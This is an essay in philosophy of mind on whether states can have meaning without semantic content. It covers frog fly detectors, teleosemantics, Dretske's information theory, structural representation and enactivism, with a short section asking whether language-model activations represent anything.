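# Meaning Without Semantic Content, and What AI Systems Represent

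## What it means to say a state has semantic content

Cognitive scientists explain much of what animals and machines do by positing mental representations, which are states inside a system that stand for something else, usually something outside it. On the usual view, such a state has semantic content: the world has to be a certain way for the state to be true or accurate, if it resembles a belief, or fulfilled, if it resembles a desire. Some philosophers hold that a state can mean something without having any such condition. "Non-semantic meaning" is a loose name for this idea and isn't tied to any single theory.

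Philosophers argue over the frog more than any other animal. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded from single fibres in frogs' optic nerves while using magnets to move objects in front of the eye. One group of fibres responded to small, dark, rounded things that moved against their background. These fibres fired strongly when a fly-sized object moved across a colour photograph of grass and flowers. They did not respond when the experimenters moved the photograph alone, or when they fixed the object to it and moved the two together. The team considered calling these fibres "bug perceivers." Yet a frog will starve among motionless food, and "any moving small object" can fool it. In the version philosophers tell, the object is often a pellet. A detector inside the frog fires at flies and sometimes at a pellet, and the frog snaps in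 both cases.

### Vehicles, contents and errors

The firing is what philosophers call the vehicle, the physical state that represents. Its content, if it has one, is the condition that must hold for the firing to be accurate, perhaps that there is a fly there now. Egan's *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* illustrates the distinction with an adding machine. Some of the machine's physical states cause others, and a mapping assigns numbers to these states so that the states that stand for 2 and 3 cause the state that stands for 5. The numbers are the content of the physical states, which are the vehicles and do all the causing.

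A state with content can get its subject wrong, which is called misrepresentation. If the frog's detector means *fly*, then firing at a pellet is an error, much like a person mistaking a white wall for a red one. Many philosophers think a state must be able to go wrong in this way to count as a representation. The belief that today is sunny, for example, is that belief partly because it would be false if the sky were grey.

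Lettvin and colleagues wrote that the frog's eye "speaks to the brain in a language already highly organized and interpreted." An engineer can read this as a metaphor for data reduction, but philosophers ask whether it is literally true. That depends on whether anything about the frog determines when the firing is correct and when it is mistaken.

### Whether "non-semantic meaning" contradicts itself

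There is a quick argument that "non-semantic representational meaning" is a contradiction in terms, like "unmarried husband." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* assumes that a representation is an object with semantic properties, such as content, reference and truth-conditions. If this is taken as a definition, a state's meaning as a representation consists of its semantic properties, so a state without them has no representational meaning. Carrying information about its causes would not make the state a representation, because smoke, tree trunks and ringing telephones also carry such information, and the same entry denies that they represent anything in the relevant sense.

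A definition only settles how to use a word, though, and philosophers have found three ways around this one.

In *Evolving Enactivism*, Hutto and Myin argue that there can be meaning without content. They accept that minds have intentionality, the property of being directed at things, but hold that in its basic form this directedness is "fundamentally contentless." On such a view, a frog is attuned to flies even though nothing in the frog could be true or false about them.

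Piccinini (2022), in *Situated Neural Representations*, keeps both representation and content but doesn't require content to be fully determinate. Theorists have never agreed on whether the frog's signal means *fly*, *something small, dark, and moving*, or *food*. Piccinini argues that content only needs to be determinate enough for the system's purposes. This is a mild departure, because a signal whose content is indeterminate between *fly* and *food* still has an accuracy condition, though an imprecise one. The signal is wrong about a plastic pellet on either reading.

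Egan holds that the vehicles are real parts of the mechanism and that their content is a "gloss," an informal description that people explaining the mechanism add for their own purposes.

The word "non-semantic" is also confusing, because philosophers use it for two different things. Most theories of content are meant to be naturalistic, which Egan describes as stating conditions for having a content in terms that are neither semantic nor intentional. Otherwise the theory would assume the meaning it is supposed to explain. Jerry Fodor put the demand this way: "If aboutness is real, it must be something else." PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* uses the word in this sense when it describes biological function as a "non-semantic property" that explains why mental states have the contents they have.

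A theory of content may start from non-semantic facts about causes and natural selection, but if it works, the states it explains are true or false. A state has non-semantic meaning, in the sense at issue here, only if it means something and there is no condition under which it would be true, accurate or fulfilled. Someone who offers biological function as an example of such meaning has usually confused part of the explanation with the state being explained.

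### Why not "fly or pellet"?

The hard part of the recipe is accounting for error. Suppose a state represents flies if and only if only flies ever cause it. If a pellet also causes the state, it cannot mean *fly*, and the best remaining candidate is *fly or pellet*. If a scrap of meat causes it too, the content becomes *fly or pellet or meat*. Anything that would have counted as a mistake becomes part of the content, so the state can never misrepresent. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Nobody has ever endorsed a theory this crude, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, but the same problem threatens any theory that ties content only to causes or correlations.

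Fodor himself proposed looking at how the causal links depend on one another. If zebras in the mist trigger a state only because horses do, and horses would trigger it even if zebras did not, then the state means *horse*. This proposal works poorly for the frog. The same sensitivity to small dark moving shapes makes it respond to both flies and pellets, so it is hard to see how either response could depend on the other.

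The more popular answer starts with biological function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. The noise is useful to doctors, but the heart's function is to pump, so a heart that pumped silently would have nothing wrong with it. On the standard account, pumping is the function because ancestral hearts pumped, which helped their owners survive and reproduce, and that is why hearts exist today. A damaged heart that cannot pump still has this function, which is why it makes sense to say that it is failing.

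Teleosemantic theories extend this thought to content. They hold that what a state represents depends on its function, or on the functions of the systems that produce and use it. If evolution kept the frog's detector because it helped frogs eat flies, the detector does not mean *fly or pellet* merely because pellets also set it off. Similarly, stopping is not a function of hearts merely because some hearts stop.

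Shea (2024), in *Can a Theory of Content Rely on Selected Effect Functions?*, distinguishes a function, which is an effect, from a success condition, which helps explain how that effect contributed to survival. The function of a frog's snapping is to get food into the frog, and it did this for the frog's ancestors when there was food in front of the tongue. That success condition gives the descriptive content. A frog whose eyes and tongue work well can therefore still misrepresent when it snaps and no food is there.

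Teleosemantic theorists differ over where to look for the condition. Ruth Millikan, who gave the first full statement of the theory in 1984, treats every representation as a message between a producer and a consumer that evolution or learning has fitted to each other. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, nearby beavers dive. Diving wastes energy unless danger is near, so the splash means danger at that place and time. The splash can be unreliable, as long as it has matched danger often enough for the divers to benefit. In the frog, the consumer is the machinery that shoots out the tongue, and that machinery needs food. So for Millikan the detector's signal means *frog food*, and a signal caused by a pellet is an error.

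David Papineau first defines the content of a desire, as the effect for which selection or learning favoured it. The content of a belief is the condition that guarantees that acting on the belief will satisfy the desires behind the action. When a hungry person walks to the fridge, for example, the belief behind the walk is true if there is food in the fridge. Frogs may well have no desires, and Papineau long doubted that the states of such simple creatures have determinate contents, but in 2016 he extended the theory to them.

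Karen Neander determines a state's content by looking at the system that produces it. Evolution can select a visual system only for sensitivities it has, and a frog's visual system is sensitive to how things look, not to their nutritional value. The state it produces therefore means something like *small, dark, moving thing*. This is awkward for the standard example. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) points out, a healthy frog that snaps at a small, dark, moving pellet makes no mistake on this view. The detector can still misrepresent, as when a frog with damage to its thalamus tries to catch an experimenter's hand or its own limbs.

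So Millikan and Neander accept the same general solution to the disjunction problem but disagree about whether the textbook case of an error is actually an error. Egan concludes that functions are too indeterminate to ground determinate contents. That seems a little strong, because each theory gives a definite answer. But there is no agreed reason, based on nature rather than the explainer's interests, to prefer one answer to the other.

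Relying on history also has an odd result. Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, a perfect physical double of himself created by a chance collision of particles. Swampman has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so on the standard view its parts have no functions and its states have no content, even though it would talk just as Davidson did. Some defenders of teleosemantics say the intuition that Swampman has thoughts is false and comes from a habit of inferring design from intricacy. Others, including Piccinini, define a trait's function by what it regularly contributes to an organism's survival and reproduction, which makes function depend less on history.

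Hutto and Myin make a more basic objection, that teleosemantics explains only a relation between organism and world that falls short of content. Mann and Pain (2022), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, find two demands in this objection. The first is that content must be able to be true or false. The second is intensionality, which means that it matters how the target is specified, so *fly* and *frog food* are different contents even if all and only flies are frog food. They argue that the objection works only if teleosemantics has to meet both demands. This matters for the frog, because its detector seems much more likely to meet the first than the second.

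### Language models and two tests

*Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* holds that reinforcement learning and explicit design can supply functions, as evolution does. It gives the example of a trained rat whose capacity to press a lever has lever-pressing as its function. Machines that learn could therefore have functions too, though whether their training confers functions of the right kind is a further dispute.

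The machines most in dispute are large language models. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how they work. The model turns each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into a list of numbers. At each of many layers, it revises these numbers by mixing in information from other tokens, so that the numbers for "it" can take in information from the noun that "it" stands for. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. The model then computes a probability for each possible next token. During pretraining, on text that often runs to trillions of words, an algorithm gradually adjusts the strengths of the network's connections to improve these predictions; given "To be or not to," the model comes to favour "be." To write, the model adds a likely token to the text and runs again on the longer text. After pretraining alone, a model continues text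 well but cannot reliably follow instructions, so developers train it further on examples of good responses and on people's rankings of its answers. When philosophers ask whether such a system represents anything, the candidate vehicles for representation are patterns in its activations.

Two questions apply to any notion of meaning, whether for frogs or for language models. The first is whether the state can be wrong. Millière and Buckner distinguish a genuine representation, which can misrepresent, from a mere causal mediator, which links input to output but cannot misrepresent anything. If the frog's detector only links movement to a tongue strike, firing at a pellet is not an error. For a state that is more like a command than a report, the question is instead whether it can go unfulfilled.

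The other question is whether what the state means helps explain what the system does. Egan borrows a list of requirements from the philosopher William Ramsey, one of which is that content be causally relevant to a representation's role in cognition. This is hard to satisfy because the vehicle does all the causing. Nerve impulses move the frog's tongue whatever they mean. Shea answers that content explains success and failure. The impulses explain why the frog snapped twice, but to explain why only the first snap fed it, we need to add that the frog represented correctly the first time and misrepresented the second. A sceptic will say that the presence or absence of food explains the difference by itself, without being the content of anything.

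The question about error is the harder of the two for a defender of non-semantic meaning. If the state can be inaccurate, it has accuracy conditions, and its meaning looks semantic after all. If it can't, the defender has to either find another way for things to go wrong, such as a response that is bad for the animal, or explain why what is left should be called "meaning" rather than "cause."

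## Information and structural correspondence

Smoke means fire, and a patient's spots may mean measles to a doctor. Nobody put a message into the smoke or the spots, so this everyday use of "mean" is an obvious place to look for meaning without semantic content. In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) called this natural meaning and contrasted it with the nonnatural meaning of words and signals, such as three rings on a bus bell, which mean that the bus is full.

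Grice gave five tests for telling natural meaning from non-natural meaning. The test that matters most for brains and machines is whether a speaker can say that something means p and then deny p without contradiction. Someone who says "Those spots meant measles, but he hadn't got measles" contradicts himself. But a speaker can consistently say that three rings of the bell mean the bus is full, and add that it isn't full because the conductor has made a mistake.

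The other tests concern wording. We can put the meaning of the rings in quotation marks (they mean "the bus is full"), ask "what is meant by" them, and conclude that somebody, presumably the conductor, meant something by ringing. None of this works for the spots, but we can restate their meaning in terms of facts by saying that the fact that he had spots meant that he had measles. Natural meaning is a relation between two facts, so the relation doesn't exist if the second fact doesn't.

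Grice then analysed nonnatural meaning in terms of intentions. Roughly, a person means something by an action if they intend it to produce an effect in an audience through the audience's recognising that intention. If I show a man a photograph of his wife with another man, it will make him suspicious whatever he thinks of my motives. If I draw the same scene, he will become suspicious only if he thinks I'm informing him and not just doodling, so the drawing, unlike the photograph, has nonnatural meaning.

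A nerve cell in a frog's eye has no intentions towards an audience, so it can't mean anything in this sense. But the test of denial still applies to it. The cell's firing can be false, as the rings on the bus can, if the cell has semantic content, but not if it has only natural meaning.

### Dretske's definition

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, gave a theory of something close to natural meaning. He started from the mathematical theory of communication, which Claude Shannon developed in the 1940s to measure how much uncertainty an event removes. A throw of a die reduces six equally likely possibilities to one, which generates log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits of information. Shannon's theory deals with amounts of information and their averages, but Dretske wanted to know *what* information a particular signal carries. This content can't be averaged, as with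 the news that a grandmother has had a stroke and the news that a daughter is getting married.

On his definition, a signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* if and only if the probability that *s* is *F* is 1 given *r* and what the receiver already knows, but less than 1 given that knowledge alone. A petrol gauge carries the information that there is some petrol left only if the reading makes this certain. The link between the signal and what it carries information about must also be lawful. A thermometer that reads 72°F carries information about the room it hangs in but not about the room next door, even if that room is also at 72°F, because the reading doesn't depend on the temperature next door.

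Dretske had three reasons for insisting on certainty. Suppose a probability of 0.9 were enough. A signal could then carry the information that a ball is red, at 0.91, and the information that it is rubber, at 0.91, without carrying the information that it is red and rubber, because the probability of both might be below 0.9. Information could also be lost along a chain of signals. If one signal carries the information that a second has occurred, and the second carries the information that a fire has started, then the first should carry the information about the fire, just as a photocopy of a photocopy preserves the text. But with a probability of 0.91 at each link, the probability of a fire given the first signal could fall below 0.9, and the first signal would then not carry that information. Finally, if a bag holds 94 red balls and 6 white ones, someone who draws a ball without looking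 doesn't know that it is red, so Dretske saw no reason to say that they have the information that it is red.

It follows that there is no false information. Dretske holds that misinformation is not a kind of information, just as a decoy duck is not a kind of duck.

Dretske still described his theory as semantic, partly because carried information is sensitive to how we describe its subject. If all the spheres in some place are plastic by accident, a neural state can carry the information that an object is spherical without carrying the information that it is plastic. Mann and Pain discuss this sensitivity, which is called intensionality. Dretske's information is intensional only up to a point, because whatever carries the information that a figure is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle.

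Few real signals pass Dretske's test, which requires that a signal give what it indicates a probability of 1. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, thought this requirement was a mistake, though not one fatal to Dretske's general plan. Scarantino, in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, gives the example of a doorbell. Children sometimes press the button and run away, so the ring never makes it certain that a visitor is at the door. Alarm calls, frowns and tracks in the snow have the same problem.

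Scarantino proposes instead that a signal carries information about something whenever it changes that thing's probability, given the background data. This requires only a correlation. Dretske wanted information to guarantee knowledge, and on Scarantino's account it no longer does. Scarantino accepts this because biologists and psychologists who talk about information in alarm calls seldom have certainty in mind.

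### A fly detector in numbers

Suppose that a fly is in front of a frog on 20% of occasions. The frog's detector fires on 90% of the occasions when there is a fly and on 10% of the occasions when there isn't. Over 100 typical occasions, this gives:

| | Detector fires | Detector silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| No fly | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

The detector fires 26 times, and 18 of these firings coincide with a fly. So the probability of a fly, given a firing, is

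18 / 26 ≈ 0.69

A firing therefore raises the probability of a fly from 0.20 to 0.69. Silence lowers it to 2/74, or about 0.03. Dretske's definition requires a probability of 1, so no firing carries the information that there is a fly, even when a fly caused it. On Scarantino's definition, every firing carries information about flies.

Mutual information measures how much the detector reduces uncertainty about flies on average. Before the detector responds, the uncertainty is

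−0.20 log₂ 0.20 − 0.80 log₂ 0.80 ≈ 0.72 bits

The same formula gives about 0.89 bits after a firing, when the probabilities are 0.69 and 0.31, and about 0.18 bits after silence, when they are 0.03 and 0.97. Weighting these by how often the detector fires and stays silent gives the average uncertainty that remains:

0.26 × 0.89 + 0.74 × 0.18 ≈ 0.36 bits

The mutual information is 0.72 − 0.36, or about 0.36 bits. A firing increases uncertainty, since 0.69 is closer to even odds than 0.20 is. Average uncertainty still falls because silence is common and almost rules out a fly.

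Eight of the 26 firings happen without a fly. Nothing in the figures makes these firings errors, though an engineer would call them false alarms. A firing at a pellet raises the probability of a fly to 0.69, just as a firing at a fly does, because 0.69 is the probability of a fly given any firing and already accounts for the eight without one. A gambler who put the chance of a fly at 69% after each firing would have judged the odds correctly, even though there was no fly eight times in 26.

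The figures also give no reason to compare the detector's firings with flies rather than with flies or pellets. Suppose a pellet set it off in all eight cases. Then a fly or a pellet is present whenever the detector fires, and by that standard every firing is a hit. This is the disjunction problem again, in numerical form. Mutual information is also symmetric, so the presence of a fly carries as much information about the detector as the detector carries about the fly, yet nobody thinks that a fly represents a frog's nerve cell.

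Making content probabilistic may not leave room for error. The philosopher Brian Skyrms describes a signal's informational content as how it shifts the probabilities, and its propositional content as the set of possibilities it leaves open. As Scarantino notes, Jonathan Birch has argued that propositional content of this kind can never be false, because the actual state of the world is always among those possibilities. For the frog, the propositional content of a firing would be *fly or no fly*.

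It seems more natural to say that the detector exaggerates if we move the frog, with its detector unchanged, to a place where flies are present only 1% of the time. A firing there raises the probability of a fly from 0.01 to about 0.08, which is a bigger proportional rise than before, but there is probably no fly. Yet the information the detector carries has simply changed with its surroundings. To call this an exaggeration, we need a reason to hold the detector to the old figure of 0.69, such as that frogs evolved to snap in places where that figure held. That reason is a fact about the detector's function, which the probabilities do not include.

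In Dretske's own account of false belief, a neural structure acquires the role of carrying certain information during learning, and that information is its content. If a later instance of the structure fails to carry that information, the result is a false belief. So for Dretske, information helps to explain semantic content and doesn't replace it.

Carried information does better on the question of whether it helps explain what a system does. If the frog catches every fly it snaps at, 26 random snaps will catch about five flies, while 26 snaps prompted by the detector will catch 18. The correlation between the detector's firing and the presence of flies explains why the detector is worth having. But it can't explain why one snap fed the frog and the next didn't, since the detector's firing carried the same information both times.

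Most of the information that things carry explains little, because nothing uses it. Rust carries information about water and oxygen, but *Representation Re-construed* discusses Ramsey's complaint that it is absurd to call rust a representation. Similarly, researchers can read board positions from the activations of Othello-GPT, a network trained on moves from the game Othello, but that alone doesn't show that the network uses this information.

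### Maps and matching structure

A street map doesn't have to change when the traveller moves, and the traveller can use it to plan a trip to a town they have never visited. It is useful because the marks on the paper are arranged like the streets. Cummins (1989), in *Meaning and Mental Representation*, treats similarity and covariance (the correlation between a detector and its target) as rival accounts of what makes something a representation. In the old scholastic version of the similarity account, seeing a red ball brought redness and roundness into the mind, so the idea of the ball was itself literally red and round, though made of mental stuff.

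Structural correspondence asks for much less. The marks need not look like what they stand for, so long as the relations match. Artiga (2026), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, restates a definition from Shea. Take a set of vehicles with a relation *V* among them, and a set of things in the world with a relation *H* among them. There is a structural correspondence if and only if some function *f* maps the vehicles onto the things so that, for every pair of vehicles *v*₁ and *v*₂,

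*V*(*v*₁, *v*₂) if and only if *H*(*f*(*v*₁), *f*(*v*₂))

If *f* is one-to-one, mathematicians call the correspondence an isomorphism. The definition also allows two vehicles to stand for the same thing.

Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, gives an example of two different things with the same structure. Four people, A, B, C and D, belong to a group in which A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A, but A doesn't know C and B doesn't know D. We can map the group by drawing four dots in a ring, numbering them 1 to 4, and joining each dot to its neighbours with a line. Dot 1 stands for A, dot 2 for B, and so on. Two dots share a line exactly when the people they stand for know each other, so the map has the same structure as the group even though dots are nothing like people and a line is nothing like an acquaintance.

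This looks like a real achievement, because only eight of the 24 possible one-to-one pairings of dots with people preserve the structure. If dot 2 stood for C and dot 3 for B, for example, the line between dots 1 and 2 would wrongly link A to C.

But they fail only because we decided beforehand to look at the relation of sharing a line. We can pair a coin, a key, a button and a stamp with A, B, C and D in any order, and then define a relation, *linked*, to suit the pairing. For one pairing, it holds between the coin and the key, the key and the button, the button and the stamp, and the stamp and the coin, and between no other pairs. Two objects are then linked exactly when their partners know each other, so the objects correspond to the group of people. All 24 pairings work if we can choose a suitable relation for each.

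Given any one-to-one pairing between two sets, and any relation on one of them, we can say that two members of the other set are related whenever their partners are. The two sets then correspond in structure by definition. Newman used this against Bertrand Russell, who had argued in 1927 that we can know only the structure of the external world. Newman replied that if we know only that there is *some* relation that gives the world a certain structure, we have learned nothing except, at most, how many things the world contains.

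His objection is just as damaging to the idea that matching structure is enough for representation. If it were, any four neurons would represent every group of four people and every group of four planets. Shea points out that the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London already corresponded to the settlements, mountains and rivers of India before anyone surveyed the country. The Survey of India was still worthwhile because it produced a map on which people could see distances and use them to find their way.

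### Structure that a system uses

Shea answers the problem by counting only structure that a system exploits. The relation between the vehicles must make a systematic difference to later processing. The things in the world that they correspond to, and the relation between those things, must matter to the tasks the system performs. The correspondence must also help explain how the system performs those tasks. This rules out Newman's invented relations, since no process in a pocket responds to whether a coin and a key are "linked."

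Shea's main example is the rat's hippocampus, a brain region containing place cells, each of which fires when the rat is in a particular spot. This firing alone is only a correlation with location. But cells for neighbouring spots also tend to activate each other, and when the rat is resting they fire in sequences that match routes through its surroundings. Before the rat sets out for food, the cells often fire in the order of the route it is about to take. The evidence suggests that rats plan with these sequences, perhaps by choosing the route with the shortest one. If so, the rat relies on a match between two relations, activation between cells and nearness between places.

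A structural correspondence can exist without being used, as in the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. Vervets have different calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually found higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards higher than snakes, so we can rank the calls in an order that corresponds to the predators' height. But the monkeys respond to each call separately and never need to compare one with another, so they use the correlation between each call and its predator but not the correspondence between the ranking and height.

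This difference is harder to define than it looks. Artiga describes a cell in a cricket's ear that switches on when there is ultrasound, which may mean that a hunting bat is near. In his example, the cell's firing rate is 50 times higher when it is on than when it is off, and ultrasound has a frequency 20,000 times higher than ordinary background noise. If we match "on" with ultrasound and "off" with noise, the relation between the firing rates corresponds to the relation between the sounds. The cricket escapes bats because the cell's states correspond to the sounds in this way. On a loose reading, the cricket exploits a structural correspondence, and so does a frog with a fly detector. Several critics, including Marco Facchin, have concluded that structural representations include mere detectors. Facchin also uses Ramsey's demand for a distinctively representational job to argue against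 the structural view.

Artiga replies that "exploit" has two readings. The cricket uses the cell's states but not the relation between them. Someone travelling from Paris to Berlin with a map of Europe does use the relation between the two dots, by looking at how far apart they are and what lies along the way. On the stricter reading, which requires using the relation, the rat qualifies but the cricket and the frog do not.

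### Whether exploiting a structure gives it content

The word "exploited" implies a standard of success, because the match has to explain how the system does something it is supposed to do. For Shea, that means producing outcomes that natural selection, learning or a contribution to survival has stabilised. He thinks a match that meets this standard has content. When one place cell activates another, this represents that the places they stand for are close together. If those places are far apart, the rat's map is wrong and the rat may take a longer route than it needs to.

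Cummins (1996) shows in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* that an error of this kind needs more than a structure. He imagines a chess program looking ahead. It needs a description of the position that would follow a certain series of moves, but it builds a description of a different position, a stalemate, and so rejects the move it was evaluating. The description is accurate about the stalemate, and the mistake is in using it for the position after the moves. Cummins calls what a structure represents its *content*, and what the system uses it to represent its *target*. He says that error occurs when the two don't match. The target depends on function, which here is the description's job at that point in the program.

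Another of his examples is a driverless car that steers by a pin running along a slot in a card. The car can drive through a maze without touching the walls if the maze's turns match the slot, but it crashes in a different maze. The card still matches the first maze as well as before, and the error is in using it in the second.

A card lying in a drawer has no target, so it isn't right or wrong about any maze. On Cummins's view it still has content, since some mazes fit it and others don't, much as the word "horse" is true of some animals and not others. That is already a semantic property. A defender of non-semantic meaning could deny that the card has any such content, but then only the match is left. Newman's argument shows that the card will match any set of the right size unless something settles which relations on the card count.

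A better way to resist Shea is to question the step from success to content. The cuts in a door key match the pins in a lock, and the key opens the door because they match. Somebody made the key for this purpose, and it can fail. But a key that won't turn because it's in the wrong lock isn't false or inaccurate. So a structure can match something, be useful because it matches, and have a standard of success without having semantic content.

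Lee and Calder (2023), in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, set out four conditions for a structural representation that help show what the rat's map has and the key lacks. The first two are that the representation corresponds to something relevant to a task and that it guides action by doing so. A key arguably meets both. The other two are that the system can use the representation when out of contact with its target and that the system can detect a mismatch. A key does nothing outside a lock and stays the same however often it fails. The rat's cells run through a route before the rat moves, and the rat can revise its map after a bad journey. Calling something inaccurate is much more natural if it is used to plan ahead and corrected afterwards. Artiga worries generally that extra conditions of this sort, rather than the structure, may be what explains representation.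 That would be a problem for anyone who thinks structure is the essence of representation, but it does little to help someone who wants the rat's map to have meaning without content.

Exploited structure helps explain why the rat can find an efficient route from a new starting point, and why it goes wrong when someone rearranges the arena. A correspondence that nothing exploits explains neither, because there are countless others like it. So a defender of non-semantic meaning can't appeal to structure alone. The remaining option is to accept that the rat uses the match, treat its map as a very elaborate key, and say that an out-of-date map is bad for the rat without being false.

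## Directedness and significance without content

Hutto and Myin (2013) take this option in *Radicalizing enactivism*, and they apply it to far more than rats' maps. They call cognition "basic" if it doesn't involve language or other public symbols, and they hold that basic cognition has no content. Basic cognition includes everything a frog does and, they think, much of what people do. They say that anyone who disagrees is crediting basic minds with features that belong only to minds with a culture. Their view is a radical version of enactivism, which treats cognition as a living body's interaction with its surroundings rather than the processing of an inner model of them.

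### The argument from covariation

The argument that Hutto and Myin give runs roughly as follows:

1. A state has content only if it takes things to be some way that they might not be.
2. Basic minds have only natural resources to work with: covariation between their states and the world, matching structure, and biological functions.
3. Covariation and matching structure are not content.
4. Biological functions do not turn them into content.
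5. So basic minds have no content.

Covariation here means the same as carried information. A correlation can't be wrong, so anyone who thinks content must allow for error will probably accept the third step.

The fourth step is more controversial. Evolution gives the frog's snap a standard, since a snap is supposed to get food. Hutto and Myin accept this, but say that "Biological normativity does not equate to norms of truth or accuracy." They also borrow Fodor's point that natural selection depends on how many flies a frog eats and not on how the frog describes them. That point isn't enough by itself to rule out content, since content may not have to be fully determinate, as Piccinini argues. Richard Goode and Paul Griffiths suggested combining the rival candidates, so that the frog represents something small, dark, moving, nutritious and so on. Hutto and Myin reply that being able to ascribe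 a content to the frog doesn't show that we need one to explain what it does.

Rupert (2018), in *Representation and mental representation*, thinks this undervalues what Dretske said about learning. Suppose a state in a farmer's brain fires at cows and sometimes at horses. When it fires, the farmer fetches a milking stool, which is useful with cows but not with horses, so only encounters with cows strengthen the link between the state and fetching the stool. On Dretske's view, the state comes to represent cows, and firing at a horse is an error. Nerve impulses, not the content, trigger each trip to fetch the stool, but the state's past connection with cows explains why it now leads the farmer to fetch a stool and not a saddle.

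Hutto and Myin could accept this whole history and deny only that the resulting state has the content "cow." Rupert answers that scientists may stipulate what "indication" means in a theory, and that we should judge the theory by how well it explains intelligent behaviour. So the dispute depends on whether appealing to content improves any explanation.

Eric Thomson, a neuroscientist, offered Hutto and Myin an example in which it seems to. A young songbird listens to an adult's song and may then go for months without singing. When it starts, it sings badly, but its song slowly comes to match the adult's. A deafened bird never gets it right. Thomson explains this by saying that the bird has stored a representation of the adult's song, and that its brain calculates how far its singing differs from that representation.

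Myin replied that listening to the adult changes the young bird's brain in ways that affect how it later learns to sing, but that this doesn't require stored content. He called this "specificity without specification", meaning that the changes are specific to one song but don't describe it. Thomson answered that systematic covariation is itself information, and that it becomes representation once it has a function and controls behaviour.

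Thomson has the stronger argument here. The bird improves because its brain registers how far the song it has just sung is from a standard formed months earlier. In Lee and Calder's terms, the bird uses the standard when the adult is no longer there and detects mismatches, neither of which a door key does. Myin can redescribe all this as wiring, but the description must still include a comparison that the song can fail. Hutto and Myin's view looks more plausible for simpler creatures.

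### Having a target

Hutto and Myin think that a frog snapping at flies is directed at them, even though its response has no content. They call this directedness *Ur-intentionality*, using the German prefix for "original" or "primitive". The frog is directed at flies because responding to flies helped its ancestors survive. Hutto and Myin keep the evolutionary history that teleosemantics appeals to, but use it to explain only what the frog is directed at.

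Steiner (2019), in *Untangling the Knot of Intentionality*, argues that philosophers have used the word "intentionality" for two properties, being directed at an object and having content. Sentences have both. "The Morning Star is bright" and "the Evening Star is bright" are directed at the same object, Venus, but differ in content. Steiner thinks that directedness is more basic, and that it belongs first to what organisms do and only later to thoughts and sentences.

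Hutto and Myin's frog is the reverse of Cummins's card in a drawer, because it has a target and no content.

Steiner reconstructs the main argument against separating targets from content. Nobody can think of Venus without thinking of it in some way, perhaps as the Morning Star. Directedness therefore always involves an aspect under which the object appears. Only content can supply the aspect, because content is how a state presents its object. So nothing can have a target without having content.

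The weak point is the claim that only content can supply the aspect, since a creature's needs and abilities may also single out one aspect of a thing. A cow treats grass as something to eat and a beetle may treat it as somewhere to hide, and it isn't obvious that either must describe the grass to itself. Hutto and Myin allow that things can look or feel a certain way to an animal, but deny that this amounts to content.

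### A bacterium in a sugar gradient

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in fairly straight runs and then tumbles, which points it in a new, more or less random direction. As it swims, sugar molecules bind to receptors on its surface. A slower chemical change in the receptors records how much sugar there was a few seconds ago. If there is more sugar now, the cell delays its next tumble. Runs towards the sugar therefore last longer than runs away from it, and the cell gradually moves towards the sugar.

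The climb can go badly in several ways. Other bacteria may eat the sugar first, which is bad luck. A mutant might sense the sugar and swim away from it, which is a malfunction. In the most interesting case, which the biochemist Julius Adler studied in the 1960s, *E. coli* swims towards D-fucose, a sugar that resembles galactose but that it can't use as food. Its machinery works normally and it reaches the place it was heading for, but it gets nothing to eat, which makes D-fucose the bacterium's equivalent of the pellet.

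One teleosemanticist can say that the receptors' signal meant there was food ahead, which was false. Another can say that it meant only that there were galactose-like molecules ahead, which was true. On Hutto and Myin's view, the cell responded inappropriately, but nothing in it was true or false.

This example suits them well. If we know what binds to the receptors, how binding affects swimming and what the cell can digest, we can predict where the cell will go and whether it will feed. Adding that it was mistaken about the D-fucose doesn't improve the prediction. The cell's chemical record is a better candidate for content. The cell steers well only if the record matches the earlier concentration, so a biologist might naturally say that a cell with a faulty record got the past wrong. But the cell can't check the record against anything, so the biologist might also naturally say that the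 mechanism is broken.

If the explanation is this simple, "directed at sugar" may just be a flattering name for a chemical reflex. Hutto and Myin reply by citing Fermín Fulda's work on bacteria. Fulda argues that the way living agents adapt to their circumstances falls between intellectual reasoning and mechanical response. But that raises the question of what makes something an agent of this kind.

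### Sense-making

Other enactivists answer that an organism maintains itself. A bacterium uses sugar to build the membrane and enzymes that let it take in more sugar. In a review of Hutto and Myin's second book, Evan Thompson describes organisms as autonomous, meaning they generate and sustain themselves, and adaptive, meaning they regulate themselves according to whether conditions are getting better or worse for them.

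On this view, sugar means something to the bacterium because it helps the bacterium stay alive. Francisco Varela, one of the founders of enactivism, pointed out that sucrose is food only for something whose metabolism can use it. When an organism acts on the difference between what helps it stay alive and what doesn't, enactivists call this activity *sense-making*.

Sense-making and Ur-intentionality give different results for a bacterium that forms by chance, like Davidson's Swampman. It has no ancestors, so on Hutto and Myin's account it has no target when it swims towards sugar. But it will starve without sugar, so for an enactivist like Thompson the sugar matters to it from the start. Thompson's view seems more sensible if the question is what sugar means *to the bacterium*.

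Thompson doesn't call sense-making contentless. He says intentional content includes how an object appears to an agent, such as how relevant it seems to the agent's needs and skills, and that none of this has to be an inner representation. He adds that such content has no correctness conditions in the representationalist's sense, though other norms may apply to it. So most of what he calls content is closer to significance than to semantic content.

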